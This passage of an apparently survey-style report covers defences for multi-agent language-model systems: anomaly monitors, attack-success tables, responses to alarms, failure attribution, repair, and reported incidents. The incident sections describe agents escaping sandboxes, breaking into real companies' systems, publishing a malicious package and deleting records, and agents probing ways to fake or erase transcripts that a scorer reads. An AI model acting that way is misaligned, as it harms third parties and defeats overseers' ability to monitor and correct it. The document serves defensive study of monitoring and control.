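SAIGuard therefore estimates how a message would affect the team. Suppose E's claim about the new bank is on its way to A. SAIGuard adds the message's vector to A's node in a copy of the graph and leaves the other nodes unchanged. A graph neural network then mixes each agent's vector with its neighbours' vectors, once for each round of discussion being predicted. This takes far less computing than running the agents, but it only approximates how they would react.

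A second network, which has learned to rebuild the states of healthy teams, then tries to rebuild the predicted ones. SAIGuard stops the message if the error for any agent, or for the team as a whole, is above a limit:

limit = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The median comes from errors in healthy runs, and the MAD is the median distance of those errors from it. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. If the median is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.02, the limit is about 0.19. A predicted error of 0.31 for A would stop E's message before A reads it.

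SAIGuard blocks a harmful message if it came from outside the team. If someone altered the message in transit between two uncompromised agents, SAIGuard deletes it and asks the sender to write it again. Rewriting wouldn't help if an injection had compromised the sender, because the sender might well write the same thing.

Shi and colleagues used teams of eight GPT-4o-mini agents with three attacks per team. The table gives attack success, with task accuracy in brackets, both averaged over chains, trees, stars and random graphs.

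| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% (84.6%) | 9.4% (87.3%) | 12.5% (86.0%) | 8.5% (88.0%) |
| Attack through a tool | 54.1% (40.2%) | 18.1% (66.9%) | 28.1% (55.0%) | 9.6% (88.2%) |
| Poisoned memory | 51.2% (52.7%) | 39.7% (77.8%) | 39.8% (75.2%) | 3.4% (94.3%) |
| Altered messages | 14.0% (77.7%) | 2.3% (86.1%) | 0.8% (88.1%) | 0.0% (89.0%) |

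SAIGuard's advantage is large for attacks through tools and memory, where checking incoming text keeps harmful content from reaching the first agent. For prompt injection, the advantage is about one percentage point. The comparison also depends on the set-up. In Miao and colleagues' own tests, with the same model and a similar memory attack, BlindGuard lowered attack success to between 7% and 10%, rather than to the 40% found in this comparison.

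The simulation SAIGuard uses for prediction seems to add little. On the memory attack, SAIGuard detected 99.0% of harmful messages, and 98.4% of its alarms were correct. Without the simulation, the figures were 96.7% and 95.2%. Most of the benefit probably comes from checking messages earlier, which a simpler detector could do too.

To find out what a message really does, researchers can run the receiving agent with and without it. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) presents an experiment of this kind, which starts from 959 saved points where a coordinator has written to an agent that will act. The researchers rerun the second agent under five conditions:

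- with the original message
- with the message hidden
- with neutral text of the same length in its place
- with a different sender's name on it
- with the message arriving only after the agent has committed to its action

The neutral text separates the effect of the message's content from the effect of having more to read. Changing the sender's name tests whether the agent obeys the content or the sender's apparent authority. These experiments could also show whether SAIGuard's predictions match what agents do. A live monitor could make a similar comparison, as MELON does for tool results, but it would need at least one extra model call for each message it tested.

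### Errors that spread without an attacker

Unintentional errors can also spread along the same edges. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) examines these *error cascades* and ways to limit them.

An error is likely to spread through a large team when each mistaken agent convinces more than one other on average. Suppose each mistaken agent tells four others, and each of those believes it 20% of the time. Each mistaken agent then convinces 0.8 others on average, so the error dies out after reaching about five agents in total. If each listener believes it 30% of the time, the average is 1.2 and the error can keep growing until it runs out of agents. If each mistaken agent then tells only three others, the average falls to 0.9 and the error dies out again. A defence can therefore prevent a cascade without catching every false message, provided it interrupts enough of them.

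Outlier detectors can catch honest mistakes as well as attacks because they don't rely on information about intent. When Zhou and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on GPT-4o teams without an attacker, accuracy on mathematics was 78.5%, compared with 52.3% for an unprotected debate. DyLAN reached 76.4%, so here too the anomaly check accounts for only a small part of the difference.

### Honest dissenters and wrong majorities

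Suppose E is right about the invoice. The supplier has changed banks, E is the only agent that has read the bank's confirmation, and the other four are relying on an old record. If E's message has the same wording as before, its vector is also the same. BlindGuard still gives E the highest score and GUARDIAN still finds the largest reconstruction error for E, so the team pays the wrong account.

Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard made both kinds of mistake on a question about the probability that a pupil would have to hand in homework. It flagged honest agents that calculated the answer in an unusual format or added assumptions. It also missed attackers that stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts, for example that substitute teachers often collect homework too. The vectors represent the general meaning of a text, so a message that follows the usual wording and changes only two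 digits of an account number might barely stand out.

G-Safeguard's training examples include attackers told to persuade the other agents of a particular answer. It might therefore wrongly flag an honest agent that argues firmly against the group, and Wang and colleagues don't report a test with such an agent.

These experiments barely show the harm of silencing an honest agent. On common-sense questions without attacks, BlindGuard left accuracy almost unchanged, at 88% to 90% in one set and 100% in another. But all the agents in those teams had the same question, so the others could answer without the silenced one. In the invoice example, only E has the bank's confirmation, so no other agent can replace it. If E received a high anomaly score, it would be safer to ask for evidence, such as a signed record like those Proof-Carrying Messages provide, before cutting E off.

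Outlier scores are misleading when most agents are wrong. Suppose A, B and C have all read the same forged letter and recommend the thief's account, while D and E recommend the correct one. If the similarity is 1 within each group and 0.2 between them, BlindGuard's average similarity is (3 + 2 × 0.2)/5 = 0.68 for A, B and C, and (2 + 3 × 0.2)/5 = 0.52 for D and E. D and E therefore get higher anomaly scores, and cutting off either of them would increase the wrong agents' majority from 3–2 to 3–1.

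The main experiments do not cover this case, because the attacker controls three of eight agents or one of four. GUARDIAN is particularly vulnerable here because it learns what is normal from the discussion it is checking. It also has little chance to act when a team agrees quickly. Without an attacker, debates between four GPT-4o agents averaged fewer than four model calls in three of the four question sets, so some must have ended before every agent had answered. If the agents agreed on a wrong answer that early, GUARDIAN could not have corrected it by removing agents later.

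SAIGuard and G-Safeguard compare a team with earlier conversations, so a wrong majority doesn't automatically become the standard. A wrong majority can still go undetected if its messages look ordinary. For example, three agents that repeat a forged letter in routine language may resemble past runs more closely than the one agent that objects.

Yang and colleagues also describe attacks that leave no outlier. For example, two hijacked agents can coordinate through messages that look harmless. In another study they cite, truthful reports led a group to a false belief, so checking each report against the facts would not have helped.

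## What can be done once a check raises an alarm?

A monitor's alarm prevents harm only if software or a person acts on it. Suppose an assistant is about to pay 900 euros to an unfamiliar account, and the monitor raises an alarm. The system could block the payment, ask the user, or advise the assistant to check the account number. The table compares these and four other responses.

| Response | What it needs | Cost of a false alarm | Irreversible actions |
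|---|---|---|---|
| Block the action | A verdict before the tool runs, and control of every route to the tool | A legitimate step fails | Prevents them if the check comes first |
| Ask a person | Someone available who can see the evidence | Delay and a needless question | Prevents them unless the person approves by mistake |
| Advise the agent | A way to add text to the agent's context | Usually small, but repeated advice can derail a task | Unreliable, because the agent can ignore advice |
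| Change how the next action is generated | Access to the model's internals, and training | The agent may abandon a good task without explanation | Often prevents them, with no guarantee |
| Isolate an agent | Knowing which agent is at fault, and control of its channels | The team loses what only that agent knows | Stops others acting on its messages, but not its own tool calls |
| Revoke authority | A list of permissions, and tools that check them at every use | All work that needs the permission stops | Prevents later ones only |
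| Roll back | A saved state from before the error | The agents repeat good work | Cannot undo them, and a rerun may repeat them |

A system often has time to do little more than hold the call, since early alarms in the tests by Kekatos and colleagues came a median of one tool call ahead. Getting the agent to refuse may not be enough. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* that a model can refuse in its text and still issue the forbidden tool call.

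The right response also depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a needless block costs the user 5 euros' worth of time and a theft costs 900 euros. Blocking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of theft is above 5/905, or about 0.6%, so it is justified even if only 3% of the monitor's alarms are correct. If the possible harm were only 10 euros, the chance would have to be above 33%, and advice would usually be the better choice.

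### Graded feedback in conversations

Advice can range from a mild caution to an instruction to refuse. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, present TrajSafe, a small language model that reads a conversation and can send the assistant an instruction before each reply. They built it for dialogue with users who pursue a harmful goal over several turns. It chooses among twelve actions in five families:

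- **Engage:** let the assistant answer normally, or add a safety note.
- **Probe:** ask what the user means, what their role is, or where the conversation is heading.
- **Shape:** keep the answer general, leave out the riskiest part, or explain a risk without explaining how to cause it.
- **Divert:** suggest a safer goal, refer the user to a specialist, or refuse while offering related help.
- **Refuse:** decline without offering an alternative.

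In one test, a parent alternated between asking for hidden spyware on a teenager's phone and asking about open parental controls. TrajSafe intervened on the two turns about spyware and let the assistant answer the other three normally.

Guo and colleagues first trained TrajSafe on examples of each action, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. At each turn, the training software tried two alternative instructions and followed both conversations to see how they developed. The reward was

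reward = 0.5 × (1 − harm) + 0.5 × calibration

where a classifier scores harm from 0 to 1. In a harmless conversation, calibration is 1 if TrajSafe stays silent and below 0.3 if it intervenes at all. One needless intervention in five turns therefore lowers the reward from 1 to 0.62. In a malicious conversation, calibration is 0 for silence and 1 for one or two interventions, and each further intervention subtracts 0.3. If the assistant refuses a malicious user without help, a silent TrajSafe earns only 0.5, so the training encourages some unnecessary interventions.

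They tested it on 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios:

| Assistant | Harmful conversations, without and with TrajSafe | Harmless scenarios refused, without and with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4%, 9.8% | 8.9%, 11.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.4%, 0.8% | 21.2%, 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4%, 0.8% | 12.3%, 15.1% |

With Llama, the guard model that reduced harm the most still left 29.5% of malicious conversations harmful, and the assistant refused 55.5% of harmless scenarios. However, the guard models in this comparison only added a fixed warning to the assistant's context. A product that withheld the reply whenever the guard model raised a flag would have stopped everything flagged. TrajSafe made each reply 34% slower, while the guard model that reduced harm the most made each reply 90% slower.

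Guo and colleagues say their work covers text in a single session and leaves tool use to future research. They used scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, but converted them into conversations first. TrajSafe's strongest action is only an instruction to the assistant, so an agent with a payment tool would also need a check that can block the tool call.

### Changing how the next action is generated

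Dai and colleagues' system, ReDiR, works inside the agent's own model. It is meant for harmful tasks that a user splits into harmless-looking requests, as in the STAC chain that deleted the last copy of a patent application. ReDiR does the following before every action:

1. It switches on a small trained add-on to the model, which then reads the whole run followed by eight special inputs.
2. It takes the model's activations at those eight positions as a summary of the risk so far.
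3. It switches the add-on off and gives the unchanged model both the run and the summary.
4. The model generates its next action. If the summary indicates a harmful goal, the model becomes more likely to choose "finish", which ends the task.

TRACE summarises runs in a similar way, but only to classify them.

To train the add-on, Dai and colleagues put the whole harmful goal into one explicit request and kept answers in which the model safely ended the task. They then trained the add-on to produce the same ending when the goal was spread over several turns. A second training objective kept the model's behaviour on harmless tasks close to the original. They discarded training runs in which the harm had already happened, because changing the next action could no longer prevent it.

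The training used 55 file-handling tasks. On 295 tasks with other tools, such as databases and web shops, attack success fell from 59.0% to 6.1% with Qwen3.5-9B, from 41.0% to 0% with Ministral-3-8B and from 63.4% to 6.8% with Gemma-4-E4B. The overall results are similar, with a fall from 48–66% to 0–7.9%, but they include the training tasks. MAGE, the monitor that keeps notes on possible risks, left attack success between 15.9% and 33.6% on the 295 tasks.

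ReDiR was much less effective against prompt injection. On AgentDojo with Qwen, it lowered the attack success rate only from 20.7% to 13.1%, while MAGE lowered it to 1.2%. This is probably because ReDiR learned to recognise malicious users, whereas in AgentDojo the users are honest and the attacker puts instructions in the data. However, the agent completed only 69.1% of harmless tasks with MAGE, compared with 88.7% with ReDiR.

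ReDiR raised no false alarms on 50 harmless tasks, but with so few tasks, the true rate could be nearly 6%. It added about 2.5 seconds to each 10-second action with Qwen. When Dai and colleagues inserted up to eight harmless requests before the harmful one to dilute the evidence, attack success stayed between 6.7% and 10% on 30 tasks. They did not test an attacker who searches for wording that defeats the summary. ReDiR requires access to the model's internals, so operators who reach a model only through a company's online service cannot use it.

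### Finding the responsible agent and step

To isolate the right agent or roll back far enough, a system has to know where the failure began. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in the Who&When dataset. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models given the same task identified the agent correctly in at most 53.5% of runs and the step in at most 14.2%.

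The decisive error may come long before anyone can see the failure. *AgentTether* examined 78 failed banking runs with a wrong or missing action. The first violated requirement came a median of four required steps before the end, and 76% of the runs violated more than one requirement. Many of the visible errors are therefore consequences of an earlier one. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that other errors have no effect because an agent corrects them later.

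The definition also requires annotators to judge what would have happened after a correction, without rerunning the system. Sometimes no single correction would have been enough. If one agent misreads the amount on an invoice and another misreads the account number, fixing only one mistake still leaves the payment wrong. For such cases, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the error whose correction would reduce the failure most.

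Later methods do better. Liao and colleagues map which steps used information from which others, trace the failure backward, and ask a language model whether correcting each of up to four candidate steps would have prevented the failure. With GPT-4o, this finds the correct step in 50.0% of Who&When's automatically generated runs and 32.8% of its longer, hand-crafted ones. Current models can now achieve much of that progress without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Depending on the model and type of run, the models identified the responsible agent in 57% to 82% of cases and the responsible step in 25% to 52%.

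Results also depend heavily on the test. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a small network on a language model's activations, finds the step in 27% to 45% of runs in Who&When and a similar dataset. It reaches 84% and 91% on two other datasets, but there it had trained on runs from the same collection, as TACIT had for its best results.

With accuracies like those on Who&When, a system that automatically isolated the agent it blamed would often isolate the wrong one. If the system misidentifies the step where the error occurred, rolling back too far is usually safer than not rolling back far enough. Restoring a point after the real error leaves the error in place, whereas going back too far only makes the agents repeat some work, which does little harm unless that work included a payment. In *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026), a language model first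 compares the diagnosis with the trace, and chooses a rollback only if it also finds that a real failure occurred.

### Repairing a failed run

A repair can succeed even when the diagnosis is imprecise. After a failed run, AgentTether links steps that share data or errors and flags steps that look unusual compared with successful runs from other tasks or with the rest of the same run. A language model then writes a diagnosis and short instructions for the next attempt, and a memory records which faults remain. The step AgentTether flagged most strongly was a median of 5.5 steps from the first violated requirement, hardly better than the 6.0 from guessing a late step.

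AgentTether's instructions still helped. Qwen3.7-max initially failed 123 of 261 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Up to three plain retries repaired 53 of them, retries with AgentTether's instructions repaired 74, and adding live checks during the retries repaired 85 (69%). In Dubey's rollback experiment, too, naming the failed check worked better than a retry alone.

The live checks are useful because agents gradually stop following the instructions. At the start, 99% of guided retries followed them, but only 71% still did after five tool calls and about half after 13. On banking tasks, adding the live checks fixed 13 runs that instructions alone had not, but caused three to fail that instructions alone had fixed. AgentTether intervened about 11 times per task in the 13 fixed runs and 29 times in the three failed ones. In those three, repeated warnings about a necessary action seem to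 have made the agent keep replanning instead of taking it.

In these tests, the benchmark identified the failed runs, but a company may not know that a run has failed. Rerunning a task on a real bank account could also repeat a payment made in the first attempt.

*AgentTether* leaves teams of agents to future work. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao et al., 2026) repairs such teams while they work and keeps the results that are still good. It lists what each part of a task must produce and the conditions the result must meet. If a result fails its check and the agent already has the inputs it needs, Dittany corrects or repeats that action. Otherwise, it adds missing work or changes the rest of the plan.

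For example, a user wants a family trip for at most $3,000. One agent returns a list of hotels and transport that breaks off halfway, so Dittany has the agent try again. Another agent then combines lodging for $2,880 with transport for $720, which is $600 over the limit. None of the hotels found so far is both suitable and cheap enough, so choosing again from them would not help. Dittany keeps the route and transport and orders a new hotel search with a limit of $2,280. The resulting trip costs $2,700.

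Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 9,000 tasks in 30 applications. The share of correct results rose from 58.0% to 84.8%, and the amount of text processed by about 18%. Dittany detected 79.2% of failed runs, and 88.3% of its alarms were correct. Their counts imply a false-alarm rate of about 12%. With Dittany, 2,838 tasks that had previously failed succeeded, but 431 that had previously succeeded failed. Ten applications that originally solved a third of their tasks or fewer account for 88% of the net gain, so a system that already works well would probably gain much less.

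Dittany's two types of repair work better together than alone. With only single-action repairs, accuracy fell to 52.5%, lower than with no repair. With only changes to the plan, accuracy was 69.2%, and Dittany used more text than with both types of repair.

AgentTether reached only 50.4% in the same comparison, also lower than the score with no repair. However, Sun and colleagues ran it without its repair memory on five of the applications, and in AgentTether's own tests, removing that memory lowered the share of repaired tasks from 69% to 52%. The result is therefore a weak basis for ranking the two systems, but it shows that a repair method can make results worse outside the setting its developers chose.

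### Why containment is not recovery

Containment stops a failure from spreading, and recovery finds and corrects what the failure has already changed. Yang and colleagues call recovery a key challenge for multi-agent security, partly because stored information can influence agents long after the exchange that produced it.

Suppose a forged email says that a supplier has a new bank account. The mail agent stores the account in shared memory as confirmed, and a second agent copies it into a supplier list. A third agent reads the list and permits the paying agent to send up to 2,000 euros a month to that account without asking for approval. A monitor then detects the forgery, deletes the email and cuts the mail agent off from the other agents, much as G-Safeguard does. Next month's payment will still go to the thief, because the paying agent can make it without the email or the mail agent.

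To recover, the operator has to find and undo all of these:

1. the paying agent's permission, and any permissions it has passed on to other agents
2. scheduled payments to the account, and completed ones, which only the bank or the recipient can return
3. the record in shared memory, and every summary or plan that an agent wrote from it
4. the supplier list, including copies that people have downloaded or sent on
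5. the monitors' own records, since a completed payment puts the thief's account in the transaction history, where the payee rule would accept it as known
6. saved states that contain the false record, because a later rollback could restore it

The operator should deal with the permission and the scheduled payments first, since they can cause new losses during the clean-up. The operator should also stop agents from writing to shared memory until the clean-up is complete. Otherwise, an agent could read the uncorrected supplier list and store the false account again. Afterwards, someone has to restore the correct account number and pay the supplier the money it is still owed.

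Searching for the account number would miss a note that reads only "use the supplier's new bank". Deleting everything the mail agent wrote would remove that note but also destroy accurate records. A more precise clean-up needs provenance for every stored item, showing which earlier items an agent used to write it. The operator can then follow those links from the forged email to the memory record, the list and the permission.

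Dittany does something similar within a single run. If a result it accepted turns out to be invalid, it reassesses the finished work that depended on that result and has the affected parts redone. But it can check only what it can observe, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that hidden state and outside effects can prevent a repair. For example, if an accountant has already downloaded the supplier list, someone has to tell the accountant that the account number is false.

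## What have deployments and incidents shown?

Most of the results so far come from benchmarks, where researchers know in advance which runs are harmful. Companies that develop language models also run monitors on their own agents, and in 2026 some of those agents broke into real computer systems. Much of the evidence about these monitors and incidents comes from the companies themselves, which limits how much readers can rely on it.

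### Checks that developers run

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 of Anthropic's agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and could reach only a gateway to the model, a shared code repository and a shared database. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed all of the team's actions offline.

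The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. They reached it from the shell, so the classifier presumably also checked the commands that wrote those notes. But the strongest protection against false messages was that the proofs themselves could be checked. An agent that reported a finished proof had to submit the file, and the proof checker Lean accepts a file only if every step follows, so the other agents didn't have to trust the report. Few office tasks can be checked this way. For example, no program can prove that a supplier has changed banks.

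The experiment shows that a large team can do difficult work while a classifier checks every command before it runs. The finished proof does not indicate how many harmful commands the classifier would catch.

Anthropic also checks for users who misuse the model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that software adds after each of Claude's responses. In reply, the model reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The assessment comes too late to stop that response, but it can alert reviewers before the user's next attempt.

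With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another model, so harm that both models miss doesn't lower it. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier evaluates each proposed action before it runs, unless an explicit rule already allows it. If the action matches a blocking rule, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and can try something else. After three refusals in a row, the software prompts the user.

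All of these checks depend on what the agent writes or does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects such monitoring to catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore also runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

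### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) compares OpenAI's report on the breach with the findings of outside investigators.

OpenAI had a monitor that reads agents' written reasoning, but it was not running on these agents. The company says the monitor it now deploys would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate afterwards, and nobody can test it on the original event. If it is right, the failure was that the monitor was not running on these agents, and a more accurate monitor would not have helped.

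METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and a message board. METR found that the agents expected a scorer to read these transcripts and had looked into ways of faking, changing or erasing them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful spoofing, all of it small in scale. METR could not rule out having missed better attempts, so the true share may be higher.

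The payee rule had a similar weakness because outsiders could write part of the history it relied on, but here the agents themselves altered the record. Proof-Carrying Messages address this by keeping the log where the agent can't write to it. An operator can get part of the same protection by having the harness save every call and result on a separate machine. A protected log can show what an agent wrote at a given moment, but no log can show whether the agent's reasoning was candid.

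The investigators also could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore could not rerun it from a chosen point with different evidence, the kind of experiment that later changed Anthropic's view of its own incidents. Henry searched both reports and found no sign that anyone had read the model's activations during or after the breach.

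Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack in which every exploit was deliberately easy and other agents had left notes on a message board on how to attack Hugging Face. None of the eight production models tested attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in environments that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. So the notes alone were not enough to make the production models attack, at least in this simulation.

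### Four intrusions found afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. According to Anthropic, all four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model has to retrieve secret data from a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

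In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task when its target became unreachable but could not, and then attacked third parties.

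Each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR and found the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January, in it. The delay of about seven months came from an incomplete list of runs to examine, not from a reviewer misjudging the transcript.

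Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The four incidents comprise seven runs, or about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts Claude reviewed. At that rate, almost all of a typical monitor's alarms would be false.

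In an exercise that is supposed to have no internet connection, any successful contact with a public address means something is wrong. The logs therefore contained a simple warning sign from the start, and ordinary software could have raised an alarm without judging the model's intentions.

The models' reasoning contained weaker signals. At its 904th action, the Opus 4.6 version wrote that some machines were probably unrelated to its challenge, and it raised a similar doubt soon after. But only 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned that possibility, while 87% described the attacks as part of the exercise. A reviewer who read 20 random passages would have had about an 18% chance of seeing any such doubt.

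### When the agent's reasoning misleads its monitor

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents.

| Monitor | When it acts | Mythos 5 | Internal model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New monitor for sandbox escapes | Before the tool runs | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers against cyber misuse | During the session | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | Before the tool runs | Blocked | Mostly missed | Blocked |
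| New offline monitors of reasoning | Afterwards | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The results for the first two monitors are weaker than they look. Anthropic built the escape monitor after the incidents to catch this kind of failure, so it is still unproven on other kinds. The misuse classifiers raised an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of the instructions, probably because the instructions describe an exercise in attacking computers. When they scored only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns, including many before the models had reached the internet. These classifiers would have stopped the intrusions by stopping the whole exercise, so Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations.

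The offline monitors failed on the most serious case. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the attack as causing no real harm. Anthropic's staff initially made much the same mistake in their July report, which attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's statements alone.

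In later experiments, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the run. This suggests that a monitor could help by judging the tool results before it reads the agent's explanation of them. It would still need to read the full history to catch chains of actions like the one that deleted the patent application.

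Asking the agent about its own actions is less dependable. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 just after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged bias in only about 23% of its answers. It acknowledged possible harm more often when told that no outside observer would see the answer. Self-assessment might therefore work less well for an agent's own misconduct than for a user's. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged the bias almost every time when they continued from the same transcript, but they were commenting on another model's actions and might acknowledge bias in their own less often.

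The researchers also reran the models with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 continued despite several such changes and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model had stopped by itself in the original run, but when the researchers repeatedly restarted it from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. It was probably luck that it stopped the first time, and an operator who used warnings instead of blocks would depend on similar luck.

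### What the company changed

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new escape monitor checks for attempts to probe or leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. When triggered, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

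A similar monitor now runs during reinforcement learning, where lowering a model's reward after an alarm may teach it to avoid the alarm instead of the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified this version to avoid encouraging evasion.

Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now use a sandbox that has no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation. They must also confirm that each task can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task tends to look for solutions elsewhere. Prompts must state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Earlier prompts described the environment instead, and the description was false. A live monitor receives the permitted scope of the exercise and ends any run that exceeds it.

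In a separate review of training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct automated warnings as false, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been.

Unintended actions occurred in Anthropic's own work with Claude as well as in exercises built by outside partners. In October, the company published examples in the report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

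### What outsiders have measured and asked for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, observed similar behaviour in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). AISI chose the task and published the findings before Anthropic analysed them, so this figure doesn't depend on the developer's account of itself. It comes from one cybersecurity challenge with the usual safeguards switched off, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would do this for ordinary users.

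AISI had also enabled internet access on purpose, as was then its standard practice, so an alarm on every contact with a public address would have been useless in these runs. A monitor would have needed information about which systems the model was allowed to access, which is why the scope Anthropic now asks its partners to supply is so important.

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes both insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. Anthropic's four incidents would not have tested a defence against either, because each involved a single model working alone.

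monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about its monitors. Monitors are now the main oversight of agents that companies use internally, and developers often build them from their own internal models. The first claim to test is that monitors cover every internal use. The next is that they would detect a "rogue internal deployment", roughly an agent operating inside the company outside its control. A third is that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The Hugging Face breach would have failed the first of these tests, and the Mythos 5 transcript casts doubt on the second.

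A first pilot with OpenAI has been announced. Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a broader plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how well people can oversee agents' actions. With that access, they could measure detection and false-alarm rates on the company's real traffic, including runs that were never sent to its monitors.

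## How far can the test results be trusted, and what stays out of view?

Tests of monitors usually contain many attacks, because researchers need enough of them to measure a detection rate. Attacks are probably rare in everyday use, so even a monitor with good test results can raise mostly false alarms.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs, of which 10 are under attack. Its monitor detects 94.3% of attacks and raises false alarms on 4.9% of harmless runs, the rates that Sequeira and colleagues report for Agent-Sentry. The monitor would flag about 9 of the 10 attacks and about 490 of the 9,990 harmless runs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

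One attack in a thousand runs is an assumption, not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

precision = a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

where a is the share of runs under attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

| Runs under attack | Correct alarms per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
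| 1 in 2 | 4,715 | 245 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 943 | 441 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 94 | 485 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 490 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 490 | 0.2% |

Most published tests resemble the top rows. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

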